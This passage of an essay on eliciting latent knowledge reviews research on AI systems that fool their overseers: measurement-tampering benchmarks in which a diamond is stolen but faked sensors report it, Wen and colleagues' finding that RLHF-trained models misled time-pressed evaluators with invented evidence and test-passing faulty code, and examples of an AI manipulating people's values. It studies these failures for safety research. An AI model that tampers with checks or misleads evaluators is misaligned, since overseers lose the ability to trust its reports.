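Each feature has a value to the judge and a strength, which is the extent to which it is present. The true value of what happened is the sum of each feature's value times its actual strength. The judge's rating is the same sum, but with the strengths he believes the features have.

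An invented example shows what this adds. Suppose the two features are "the diamond is in the room" and "the picture shows a diamond", and in every training case the judge believes either both or neither. He rates the cases where he believes both at 10. These ratings fit a judge who gives the diamond 10 points and the picture none, but they fit the reverse equally well. The overseers then stage a theft behind a photograph and explain to him what they did. He believes that the picture shows a diamond and that the diamond is gone, and he rates the result at 0. He must therefore give the diamond 10 points and the picture none.

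Lang and Forré would now call the belief model complete, because the combinations of features he has believed in are varied enough to determine, by adding and scaling them, his value for every combination that could really occur. The designers can learn how bad he would think the transistor attack was from how he judges a theft he understands, even if he can't detect the attack.

But to score the transistor attack correctly, the designers also need to know whether the diamond is in the room, and the judge's rating reflects only what he believes about that. Lang and Forré assume that the designers have a function that gives the actual strength of every feature, including features the judge could never check. In the vault example, the direct translator would have to compute that function. Lang and colleagues had already suggested letting people question the AI about what they can't see, and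 noted that this is close to the ELK problem.

Nobody can write down all the features a real person uses, so Lang and Forré also look for a substitute that need not match them exactly. A belief model covers the true one if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. Designers can use a covering model in place of the true one if it is also complete. Lang and Forré prove that a model covers the true one when a linear map takes its features to the human's and fits the human's beliefs about the observations.

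They suggest that large pretrained AI models might supply the features for such a substitute, partly because sparse autoencoders use a linear map to turn a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and they leave testing it to others. It also has the same difficulty as the earlier example of units A and B, where the overseers had two internal features and no label showing which one tracked the diamond.

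### Benchmarks for detecting tampering

Experiments can test whether a method distinguishes a safe diamond from a fake if the experimenters know the truth and withhold it from the method. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets for this purpose in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and the truth about some outcome. When every measurement reports the good outcome, the example is a real positive if that outcome happened and a fake positive if it didn't.

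Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they may not be. A method can use the texts and measurements from both parts, but it never gets the true labels for the untrusted part. Roger and colleagues put no known tampering in the trusted part because labeling it correctly would require a further measurement, such as a human's judgment, and they want methods that work even when the AI can fool that measurement too.

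One of the datasets is based on the best-known example of the problem. It consists of short computer programs in which a list called a vault contains an object called a diamond at the start. A protector and a robber each run code, and three commands then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description. The untrusted training data contain about 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones.

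| Dataset | A typical fake positive | How the detection methods did |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone, but altered code still reports one | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI forges a bank's website instead of making the profit it was set | One method did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Unrelated editing instructions happen to produce the three properties being checked | One method clearly beat the baselines |
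| Function correctness | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | No method beat the baselines |

The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. For comparison, Roger and colleagues trained detectors on the true answers.

All the methods start with a language model, and most first train it to predict the measurements, much as the SmartVault's predictor forecasts the footage. The most successful method, probing for evidence of tampering, then trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognize untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree. Such disagreement suggests that someone tampered with only some of the measurements. The classifier is meant to also detect cases where the tampering affected all of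 them.

Another method trains a classifier to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones. It assumes that fakes look stranger than genuine but unfamiliar successes. A third strips the internal activity of information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains the classifier on trusted cases, so that it has to use something else.

On the generated stories, a detector trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the methods failed to extract all the available information. Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the diamond dataset, writing in one place that no method came close to the detector trained on the true answers and in another that four did. They couldn't tell whether the poor results on text properties and function correctness were due to weak methods or unrealistic data.

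The largest model in these experiments had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results are best treated as preliminary. The fixed datasets also contain no examples from an AI trying to avoid detection. A planner searching for plans that have good predicted footage and pass one of these detectors might find the fakes that the detector misses.

A current language model could probably solve some of the datasets if someone asked it for the truth. Roger and colleagues got the true answers for the stories by asking GPT-4. They doubt that asking would be reliable when a model understands the situation better than people do, because it might then act as a human simulator.

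### Why tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden facts

Roger and colleagues give two reasons why detecting tampering may be easier than getting an AI to reveal arbitrary knowledge. One is that failed tampering tends to leave evidence. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will disagree. If it honestly tries to guard the diamond and fails, both cameras will show an empty pedestal. A plan is therefore more likely to involve tampering if carrying it out badly would have produced suspicious evidence. Probing for evidence of tampering is an attempt to use this difference.

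The other reason is that different things make the measurements agree in real and fake cases. If the diamond is safe, both cameras show it because it is there, but if it is gone, they agree because someone coordinated the forgeries. Suppose an investigator understands how the predictor works only in ordinary cases, and examines how it arrived at its forecast for the first camera. In a real case, he would recognize the computation that represents the diamond and could guess what the second camera will show. He would find the computation unfamiliar in a fake case and have no idea what to expect from the second camera.

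Both arguments could fail. Some tampering may leave no evidence even when it goes wrong. Evidence of tampering also doesn't show who was responsible, so a detector might flag a plan in which the AI protects the cameras from someone else. The argument about agreement works only if the predictor computes only once whether there is a diamond and uses the result for every camera. Even then, a predictor that reused its diamond variable, as in the *Matrix* example, would make its forecasts in the usual way, and the investigator might see nothing unusual.

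Roger and colleagues call their view speculative, but it gives overseers a reason to install more than one sensor. Even if the AI can fool every one of the sensors, each extra one is another thing it could get wrong when it attempts a forgery.

### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Lang and colleagues' simulated judges make exactly the mistakes specified in the formal model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tested whether ordinary RLHF, with no intent to train a language model to mislead, would make it better at convincing evaluators without making it correct more often.

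In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. For each task, Wen and colleagues compared the model before and after RLHF on 250 questions, and didn't tell the evaluators which version they were judging.

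The question-answering model was trained in two ways. One used a reward model that imitated people's judgments of arguments on this task, and the other used a reward model that learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different AI models. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests, which is similar to how the students checked programs.

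| Training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the evaluators approved of the models' work more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but the models were correct hardly more often. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

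The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each setting, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

The models had learned to present wrong answers better. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% and was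 much easier to recognize as faulty.

An internal probe that detects deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did little better than chance on these, so the doubt about audits that rely on planted properties seems justified.

Nobody had tampered with anything the evaluators saw. They had the passage or the program in front of them and mainly lacked time. The mildest idealization, a judge who draws every conclusion his evidence supports, would therefore have removed most of these errors, because he would have read the whole passage and worked through the program line by line. The experiment doesn't test cases like the replica on the pedestal, where the evidence itself is missing.

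The experiment already contains something like an idealized judge. The correct answers to the reading questions are the verdicts of three to five people who had no time limit, and a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests (34 on average) written by people who also had no time limit. The error rates therefore show how far judges with limited time fall short of those without a limit. If the people without a limit shared a mistake, it would be counted as correct.

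Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on these correct answers. The models then became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled the evaluators far less often. For tasks like these, where patient people can find the answer, better labels seem to remove much of the incentive to mislead.

But it may matter whether training uses the patient judge's own verdicts or a model's imitation of them. The task-specific reward model imitated the judgments of people who had also worked without a time limit, yet training with it still raised the evaluators' error rate by 15.6 percentage points, the largest increase in the study. Those people may have made some of the same mistakes as the hurried evaluators, or the reward model may have imitated them inaccurately in ways that the language model learned to exploit.

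Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time, so their results can't show how quickly errors would fall if evaluators had more of either. They also pointed out that most research on AI assistance for evaluators, such as critiques or debates, had not tested it on errors this misleading. An assistant that catches ordinary mistakes could still miss the ones that remain after a model has learned what its evaluators overlook.

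## Replaced people and manipulated judges: harms that careful checking may miss

The diamond stands in for things that matter more. Suppose a powerful AI runs much of the world, and camera footage shows people who look healthy and seem to be living the lives they want. Christiano and colleagues ask why the people look that way. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs and kept them safe, and working cameras recorded their normal lives. But other events could produce the same footage.

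### Ways to look safe without being safe

Christiano and colleagues list several such histories. The footage may not come from the camera. The camera's light detectors may have failed, or the camera may work perfectly but point at a moving picture of a person. It may be recording automata made to look like people. The people may be actors who have trained to seem happy. Or the original people may still be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

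A second camera or an inspector might expose the moving picture. An automaton would be harder to catch if it felt and sounded like a person. The actors are people and would pass any medical examination, so an inspector would have to find out about their past or their real feelings. Questioning people wouldn't expose the tiny computers, because the computers could supply the answers.

In all these histories, things look normal only because somebody did extra work. A screen can show almost anything, so it shows people going about their business only if someone has carefully made the picture look that way. Someone who controlled a woman's neurons could make her behave in many more ways than usual, so she would still act like herself only if the controller were impersonating her.

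Christiano and colleagues therefore want a reporter that can tell the ordinary history from all the others, but it doesn't have to explain what happened instead. If a kidnapper left a double in a man's place, they would accept even the answer that the resemblance "just happened by chance", because the overseers would then know that the ordinary explanation was false. Christiano and colleagues use this test informally to decide whether what a reporter hid matters.

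### The swapped chair and the capital of France

A woman looks at a chair at 7:05 pm and again at 7:06. It looks the same, and she assumes this is because it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If someone swapped the chair in between, her explanation is false. The new chair looks the same only because someone chose it to match. A reporter that confirmed her explanation would be unambiguously wrong, even if the swap relied on principles she had never heard of.

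The same is true if someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. People might disagree about whether it was still the same chair, as they do about the ship of Theseus, whose parts were gradually replaced. But "nothing has happened to it" would be false either way. If nobody touched the chair, the reporter should say that it is the same one, even if the AI describes the world as constantly changing fields and has no concept of a lasting object.

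Tracing an object's history can also avoid questions about what the object is. If an AI makes a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. But the overseers can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Christiano and colleagues hope to check in a similar way that people's thinking has developed normally.

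The overseers' explanation doesn't have to be scientifically correct. Suppose they believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI's model of the world includes viruses. If ten people catch flu at a party, the reporter should report that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that the overseers use the word for. It should not report miasma if someone poisoned the guests one by one. Christiano and colleagues admit that miasma is too vague a concept to provide a fair counterexample to a training method.

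Tampering inside the brain shows how much the standard depends on what the human can explain. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". She assumes that he knows the answer and is being honest, and her assumption refers to something real in his brain even if she has no idea how memory works. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer and makes him say it, it is wrong to report that he said "Paris" because he learned it in school.

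Alice then asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". She can explain his answer only as chance. If tiny machines made him say "7" by changing the electrical field in one of his neurons, Christiano and colleagues would still accept "randomness" as the reporter's answer. They treat the detailed chemistry of neurons and of tiny machines as noise, since Alice understands neither. Similar machines therefore count as a deception only when they replace something Alice can explain.

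### An advertisement that takes five years to work

Probably nobody would mind about the 7, but the same tolerance extends to influences that could ruin a life. In another example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to fill the world with paperclips. Five years later she decides that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them. If she looked back over those years, she would find nothing wrong, because she had eaten, stayed healthy and changed her mind as people normally do.

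Christiano and colleagues don't expect the reporter to warn a human judge that she is being manipulated. Their narrow questions can reveal that the people on camera are dead, but can't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. The questions would also miss a virus that slowly changed the judge's values with few other symptoms.

This gap is serious because of how they hope to use honest answers. Each person would judge only the near future, such as whether she will be fed and unharmed tomorrow, rather than ask the AI which distant future would be best, because people today may lack the concepts to understand that answer. She would choose which possible version of herself to trust with the next decision. That version would choose another, and so on through a long series of people who, with luck, grow wiser. The AI would then choose today's action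 by predicting what the last of them would want.

The prediction can be rough, because the AI mostly has to keep people safe and gather resources that they can use once they have worked out what they want. But if the advertisement influences someone early in the series, the last person may want paperclips, and the AI would count a world full of paperclips as a success. The AI might also find it easier to make people satisfied than to achieve anything for them. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would have people from one possible future evaluate a different one, so that making a future's inhabitants easy to please would not improve its rating.

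### Comparing futures that looked equally good

The proposed remedy for manipulation depends on manipulation being rare. Before the woman sees any advertisement, she doesn't much care which one it will be, and she would trust any of the resulting versions of herself equally. Nearly all of them would think a life of making paperclips was a bad idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 possible advertisements. After 999 of them she would rate that life at 5 out of 100, and after the marketer's she would rate it at 100. Her average rating is about 5.1, so the AI can conclude that she wouldn't want it, even if nobody knows how the marketer's advertisement works or that someone has manipulated her.

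The average has to include advertisements that the marketer would never show her. The 110 vault plans that looked safe on camera were mostly fakes because the planner had discarded everything else. Similarly, if the marketer has discarded every advertisement that doesn't work, an average over the rest will favor paperclips. Christiano and colleagues would therefore include futures in which the manipulator acts differently. The AI would then have to work out what another intelligent agent might have done, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a solution to ELK would let us ask about this. The AI would also have to reason roughly as well as the manipulator, or at least understand in general terms what manipulators try to do.

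They also give a counterexample. Suppose a slight change in the composition or pressure of the air would gradually drive people mad, too slowly for observers to notice. If 1,000 mixtures seem equally good and only ten of them keep people sane, the average will mostly reflect the views of the 990 versions of each person who are going mad. The average doesn't distinguish the sane minority's unusual conclusion, which comes from being able to think properly, from the one in the advertisement example, which came from manipulation.

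Christiano and colleagues suggest giving more weight to conditions that resemble those people have historically lived in, rather than to whatever would happen by default, which other manipulators may also have influenced. They see the danger from altered air as a general risk of rapid technological change and expect a slow, cautious approach to handle it. That seems reasonable when nobody is trying to find the most harmful mixture, but a manipulator could look for changes that seem small and familiar, such as an advertisement, but have large effects.

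Some critics make the more basic objection that there may be no single state of knowing all the facts, and that a person's verdict can depend on how she learned them. Suppose there are 1,000 accurate ways to explain a plan to her, and 600 lead her to approve of it while 400 lead her to reject it. Averaging her verdicts gives the split, but it doesn't show which explanations helped her think clearly. On some questions people would settle on a few sensible answers, and averaging might work well. On others they have views about how to weigh the information, and would call a simple average biased. Sometimes they wouldn't converge at all, and the AI should then put little weight on their opinion.

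One reply is that an answer isn't unambiguously bad if people would accept it after some reasonable presentation of the facts. The order in which people hear the evidence also affects their judgments less when the question is whether a diamond is in a room than when it is whether a life is going well, and ELK is only about the first kind of question. But an AI that searches through enough plans may find some that people would approve only after a very particular presentation. The reply is therefore more convincing for reports about the diamond than for the long series of judgments that is supposed to guide the AI.

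### Whether differences that nobody can detect matter

If the woman enjoys making paperclips, and the automata are perfect company, one might ask what anyone has lost. Robert Nozick, whose account of knowledge Demski used, raised a similar question in *The Experience Machine* (1974), which imagines a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to her brain, would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, and suggested that they want to live "in contact with reality".

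Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the argument as an inference to the best explanation. If most people refuse a more pleasant life because it isn't real, the best explanation may be that contact with reality is good in itself. Nozick's 1989 version rules out several other explanations for refusing. People who enter forget having done so, and nobody has to stay outside to help others, because everyone can use a machine.

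Dan Weijers gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). But about a third of them gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had told readers to ignore.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave it. Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that each version of the question went to 24 students. In one version, the real life outside was in a maximum-security prison, and in another it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87% would stay in the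 machine rather than go to prison, and 50% would stay rather than move to Monaco.

De Brigard attributes these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. People want to stay where they think they already live, whether that is reality or a machine. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also points to risk aversion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine with the 13% who chose reality in De Brigard's experiment, but it doesn't mention that reality in this case meant prison. The result for Monaco is better evidence, since half the students turned down a very pleasant real life.

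Even so, those students may have wanted to keep their friends. Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that leaving De Brigard's machine would mean losing every existing relationship. When De Brigard told students that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay. Smith's own test put more emphasis on having to start again and used a more varied group, and 71% chose to stay.

Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. Participants judged which life would be best for him from now on, ignoring the effects on his family and friends. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's version.

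Three changes produced this difference of about 40 percentage points. Removing distractions from the story added 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and dividing his past equally between the machine and reality added 12. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce attachment to the status quo, but the equal division of his past, which was aimed most directly at that bias, accounts for less than a third of the total. About 45% of participants still chose reality for Boris, even though he would enjoy it much less.

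Rowland changed the story again so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 chose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection, noting that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference and that people with no preference should have divided about evenly between the two boxes.

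The objection therefore looks weaker than the encyclopedia suggests, but a choice between equally happy lives doesn't show how much people value reality. Even someone who is nearly sure that hedonism is true has a reason to pick the real life just in case, since she gives up no pleasure by doing so. Rowland's explanation is that many people value both reality and pleasure but give more weight to pleasure. Suppose someone thinks contact with reality is worth 10 points and the machine would give Boris extra pleasure worth 15. She will choose the machine for him in Weijers's version and reality in Rowland's. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, notes that hedonists take the variants to show that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism. But we would expect the same responses if most people cared about reality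 to a limited extent.

Later experiments suggest that other people are a large part of what makes reality valuable. In 2018 Weijers offered American participants a machine in which they would meet "enhanced versions" of their favorite people, but nobody real. Of 140 people, 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and were permanently out of contact, and 68% thought they should accept. If imitations were as good as the originals, the departure of family and friends should have made little difference. These figures come from workshop slides and compare two separate groups, but the gap is far too large to attribute to chance.

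People also seem more willing to change their feelings than to lose touch with their surroundings. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% would accept an experience machine, while 53% would accept a pill that made their experiences more pleasant. The pill doesn't replace the world a person perceives, so its higher acceptance rate doesn't show that people are indifferent to reality.

Philosophers have not proved much more reliable than anyone else. *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, by Guido Löhr, reports that some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it, and presents evidence that expert philosophers are not immune to such biases. In that study, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or embellished the story, compared with 39% of other people.

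Shelly Kagan's thought experiment about a businessman is the closest to Christiano and colleagues' trained actors. In one version, the businessman dies happy, rightly believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In the other, he has the same experiences, but everyone was deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think the second life is worse. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued that moral judgments distort such comparisons. For example, an honest life contributes something to the world, but that doesn't show it is better for the person living it.

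This is a fair criticism of an argument about well-being, but it matters less to people deciding what an AI should protect. A mother who refuses the machine because of her children breaks the rules of Nozick's thought experiment, but she also shows that she wants her real children to be safe, not merely to appear safe. Whether she wants this for her own good or theirs makes no difference here. The timing of the question matters more, because someone who has forgotten entering the machine will report that everything is fine, and so will the woman who now loves paperclips. Their objections count only if somebody asks them beforehand.

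### Caring about things nobody understands

The people in these surveys understood the difference, even though they couldn't have detected it from inside the machine. But people affected by an influence on the brain that works by unknown principles may not have the concepts to describe it. In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, the LessWrong user Q Home (2025) argues that this limits how much it can matter to them, because people by default care only about things they could in principle easily comprehend or influence.

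The argument is that nobody could have pursued something incomprehensible in the past, so it could not have become part of human values, and new values grow out of old ones. People care about diamonds and pictures of diamonds, much less about the individual atoms in a diamond, and least of all about quantum entanglements between those atoms and other things. They can care about an object without knowing the underlying physics. A caveman who has never heard of atoms can care about his spear because he understands how it behaves.

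If this is right, overseers would not have to protect an endless list of things that no human has thought of. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* describes a patient who knows nothing about the human body. If her doctor says that something she can't understand will kill her unless he changes it, she still knows the part that matters to her. If he wants to change something in her body without having considered whether he needs to, she can tell that he doesn't respect her values.

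The LessWrong user Davidmanheim objected that people pursued delicious food for thousands of years without understanding the chemistry of food or the brain. Q Home replied that they could still understand that some foods tasted better than others, which was all they needed to know. TsviBT gave the harder example of friendship. A friend is a mind that we never fully understand and that can always surprise us, which is part of the point of having a friend.

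Q Home answered that people care about comprehensible properties of incomprehensible things. For example, people can easily want nobody to tamper with a computer game's random number generator, even if they find it hard to care which number it will produce next. Similarly, someone can want her friend to remain herself without understanding her friend's mind. TsviBT thought this described short-term ways of acting on human values and left out the values themselves.

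Q Home's answer preserves the principle, but it also means that harms from unknown causes count again. People can easily understand the statement "Nobody has taken control of my friend's brain," and tiny computers in her neurons would make it false however they worked. So the limits of people's comprehension restrict the terms in which they can object, but many of the things they object to may still happen in ways they don't understand.

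Somebody would then have to decide whether an event that the AI describes in unfamiliar terms counts as taking control of the friend. TsviBT argued that an AI capable of killing everyone would have to do a lot of novel thinking, so human values must be able to carry over to new concepts. Researchers can train a system to read the position of cheese in a maze from an AI's internals because they can check where the cheese is, but they have no such check for ideas that nobody yet knows how to evaluate.

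Q Home proposes to build up to those ideas gradually. The overseers would start with a simple model that treats a diamond as a basic object, then move through more complex models to one that describes clouds of atoms. At each step they would automatically find whatever corresponded to the diamond. This would require an AI that forms its concepts in a special language whose complexity people can measure. TsviBT replied that making such an AI useful as well as safe would mean solving almost the whole alignment problem again. Q Home agreed that defining the language more or less restated the problem, but maintained that the measure of comprehensibility was a real step towards solving it. Nobody has yet stated the idea precisely enough to prove that it works.

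The proposal includes a rule against the kind of manipulation that Christiano and colleagues leave out. The AI may influence people through things they easily understand, but must not exploit finer details that they don't. For example, an AI that paints cars pink is allowed to change people's minds by letting them notice the color, but not through strange subliminal effects of pink on the brain.

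Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that humans and AIs would agree about what is simple, and pointed out that what is easy to do depends on the available technology. Pink paint comes from a complicated industry, and an AI starting from nothing might learn to manipulate people before it could make any. Once holograms or ways of influencing the brain became cheap and common, the rule might permit them too. Q Home replied that the AI should either not build technology as hard to comprehend as hacking a human, or keep its effects away from people. To apply that to the paperclip advertisement, the AI would have to recognize that these ten seconds worked differently from any other advertisement.

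## Whether the standard is a form of verificationism

People who refuse the experience machine care about a difference they couldn't detect from inside it. Some philosophers would reply that a difference nobody can ever detect is not a real difference. The ideal-judge standard seems to imply something similar about the diamond, because if a replica would convince the judge, the correct report is that the diamond is safe.

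Nobody in the ELK debate seems to have called this standard verificationist. The closest is a comment on *ELK Thought Dump* that describes pragmatism as roughly the view that knowledge is whatever the scientific community eventually agrees on. The comment adds that a pragmatist approach to ELK would rule out on principle any counterexample in which the predictor's knowledge goes beyond human science. The transistor attack is one such counterexample. The commenter who had recommended pragmatism replied that he meant something closer to Richard Rorty's version than to Charles Sanders Peirce's, and the exchange ended there. Whether the standard is verificationist is still an open question, and the answer depends on which kind of verificationism we mean and what we use the judge for.

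### Verificationism about meaning

The best-known kind of verificationism is about meaning. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, wrote in 1936 that "the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification". In *Language, Truth and Logic*, published the same year, A. J. Ayer argued that a sentence makes a factual claim to someone only if she knows which observations would count for or against it. He wanted to exclude metaphysical claims, such as those about "the Absolute", but not claims about diamonds.

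A handout from the University of Notre Dame (2011) divides verificationism into two tasks, first saying which sentences report observations and then saying how every other meaningful sentence must be related to them. Ayer, like many of his allies, thought that we directly perceive only sense data, such as a bright patch in the visual field. On that theory, it is hard to see how "there is a diamond on the pedestal" could report an observation, so the verificationist needs a rule that relates it to sentences about sense data.

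Ayer's first rule was that a sentence is meaningful if, together with other premises, it entails an observation that those premises don't entail alone. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that this rule counts nearly every sentence as meaningful. If we add the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" to "the Absolute is lazy", we can deduce "this is white", so the claim about the Absolute counts as meaningful. Ayer revised the rule in 1946, but three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new version was still far too permissive.

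Even a successful rule would exclude very little in the SmartVault, because Ayer asked only that a statement be verifiable in principle. A statement is verifiable in principle if we can say what observations would settle it, even if nobody can make them in practice. Ayer's example, which he took from Schlick, was that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could go there in 1936, but anyone could say what a traveler would have to see. By Ayer's standard, the statement was therefore already meaningful before a Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959.

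Peirce had already considered the difference in 1878, when he imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, so that nothing ever presses on it or scratches it. He argued that it would not be false to call this diamond soft, because what would have happened in a test that never took place is a question about how to arrange our language rather than a question of fact. He later decided that this was a mistake, and in 1905 he wrote that the diamond really was hard, since its hardness is connected to all the other properties that make it a diamond.

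On the view Peirce held in 1878, an owner who never inspects a replica might not be wrong to call it a diamond. On his later view, and on Ayer's, the owner is wrong, because a scratch test would have exposed the replica. A verificationist about meaning can therefore agree with Christiano and colleagues about almost every fake in the vault, even when a thief has removed every trace, since somebody standing beside the pedestal could have watched the theft. In 1946 Ayer explained statements about the past similarly, in terms of what people would have observed under the right conditions, though such explanations risk the conditional fallacy.

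*This Territory Does Not Exist*, a LessWrong post, defends a stricter view. It argues, with some caveats, that beliefs are meaningless if they don't constrain what we expect to observe. "The diamond is safe" and "the diamond is gone and I'll never notice" lead the diamond's owner to expect the same observations, so on a strict reading he can't really believe one rather than the other.

*The Useful Idea of Truth*, another essay from the same community, starts from an experiment with children. Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and somebody moves it while she is away. Children over about four say that she will look in the basket, because they can track where the marble is separately from where she thinks it is. A three-year-old tracks only where it is. The essay holds that any meaningful belief has a truth-condition, a way the world could be that would make it true or false. A human simulator,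 asked about the marble, in effect reports what Sally believes.

The story shows how ordinary it is to distinguish a fact from someone's belief about it. It doesn't refute a verificationist, because the children know where the marble went, whereas no one is in their position if a thief removes every trace and nobody else saw him. But the strict verificationist has to explain why the distinction should stop making sense once the last witness is gone.

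### Truth as the result of ideal inquiry

Other philosophers accept that a statement has meaning but tie its truth to inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) lists several views that arguably imply every truth is knowable. For Peirce, truth is what investigators would agree on at the limit of inquiry. For Hilary Putnam, at one stage of his career, it was what we would believe in ideal epistemic circumstances. Michael Dummett's antirealism holds that any truth is verifiable.

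These views come much closer to the ideal-judge standard. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam compared ideal circumstances to the frictionless planes of physics, which nobody can build but real surfaces can approximate. He distinguished truth from what people are currently justified in believing. People were once justified in believing that the earth was flat and later lost that justification, though the earth's shape hadn't changed. By the same reasoning, he could say that an owner watching a photograph of his diamond has a justified but false belief. Putnam later gave up this account of truth.

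Dummett began from what it takes to understand a sentence. We learn "the diamond is gone" by learning when to say it, and we show that we understand it by using it properly. He doubted that anyone could acquire or show a grasp of conditions that nobody could ever recognize. One of his examples is Jones, a man now dead who never faced danger. Dummett questioned whether "Jones was brave" must be either true or false if nothing we could learn would bear on it. An untraceable theft raises a similar problem. A follower of Dummett might refuse to say that the diamond must be either in the room or not, which its owner would probably find hard to accept.

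### Whether only verifiable differences matter

A person could reject verificationism about meaning and truth and still hold that only verifiable differences matter to how well things go. She would agree that the diamond is gone but think that a loss nobody can detect isn't worth preventing. This is a claim about value, so evidence about what people want from life is relevant to it in a way that it isn't to claims about meaning or truth.

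Q Home's view that people care only about what they could easily comprehend or influence is easy to confuse with this one, but comprehending something is different from verifying it. One of Q Home's examples is hacking a video game by searching the computer's memory for the player's remaining lives. The search often finds two variables, one that controls the real number and another that controls the number on the screen. Most players would immediately understand that changing the number on the screen won't keep them alive. They could understand this just as well about a game that would never end, in which the real number would never have a noticeable effect.

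| Claim | What it implies about a theft that nobody could ever uncover |
|---|---|
| A statement is meaningful only if some possible observation bears on it | "The diamond is gone" is meaningful, because a witness could have seen the theft |
| A statement is true only if ideal inquiry would accept it | It isn't true that the diamond is gone |
| Only verifiable differences matter | The diamond is gone, but this is no loss |

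The table uses Ayer's generous notion of possibility for meaning and a stricter one for truth, which requires inquiry to start from the evidence that remains. If ideal inquirers could also have been present at the theft, they would have seen it too. How we idealize the inquirer therefore matters at least as much as which doctrine we choose.

### What each use of the judge commits us to

Someone who uses the judge's verdict as evidence is not committed to any of these claims, since she accepts that he could be wrong.

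Using training labels doesn't commit anyone to verificationism either, since people who worry about mislabeled thefts can't think the label determines where the diamond is. But they may still train the same reporter a verificationist would, because their philosophical views affect gradient descent only through the labels they supply.

Defining the correct answer as the judge's verdict is more serious, but it leads to verificationism only with a further assumption. The argument has three premises:

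1. The report "the diamond is in the room" is correct if and only if the idealized judge would conclude that the diamond is in the room.
2. A report is correct if and only if it is true.
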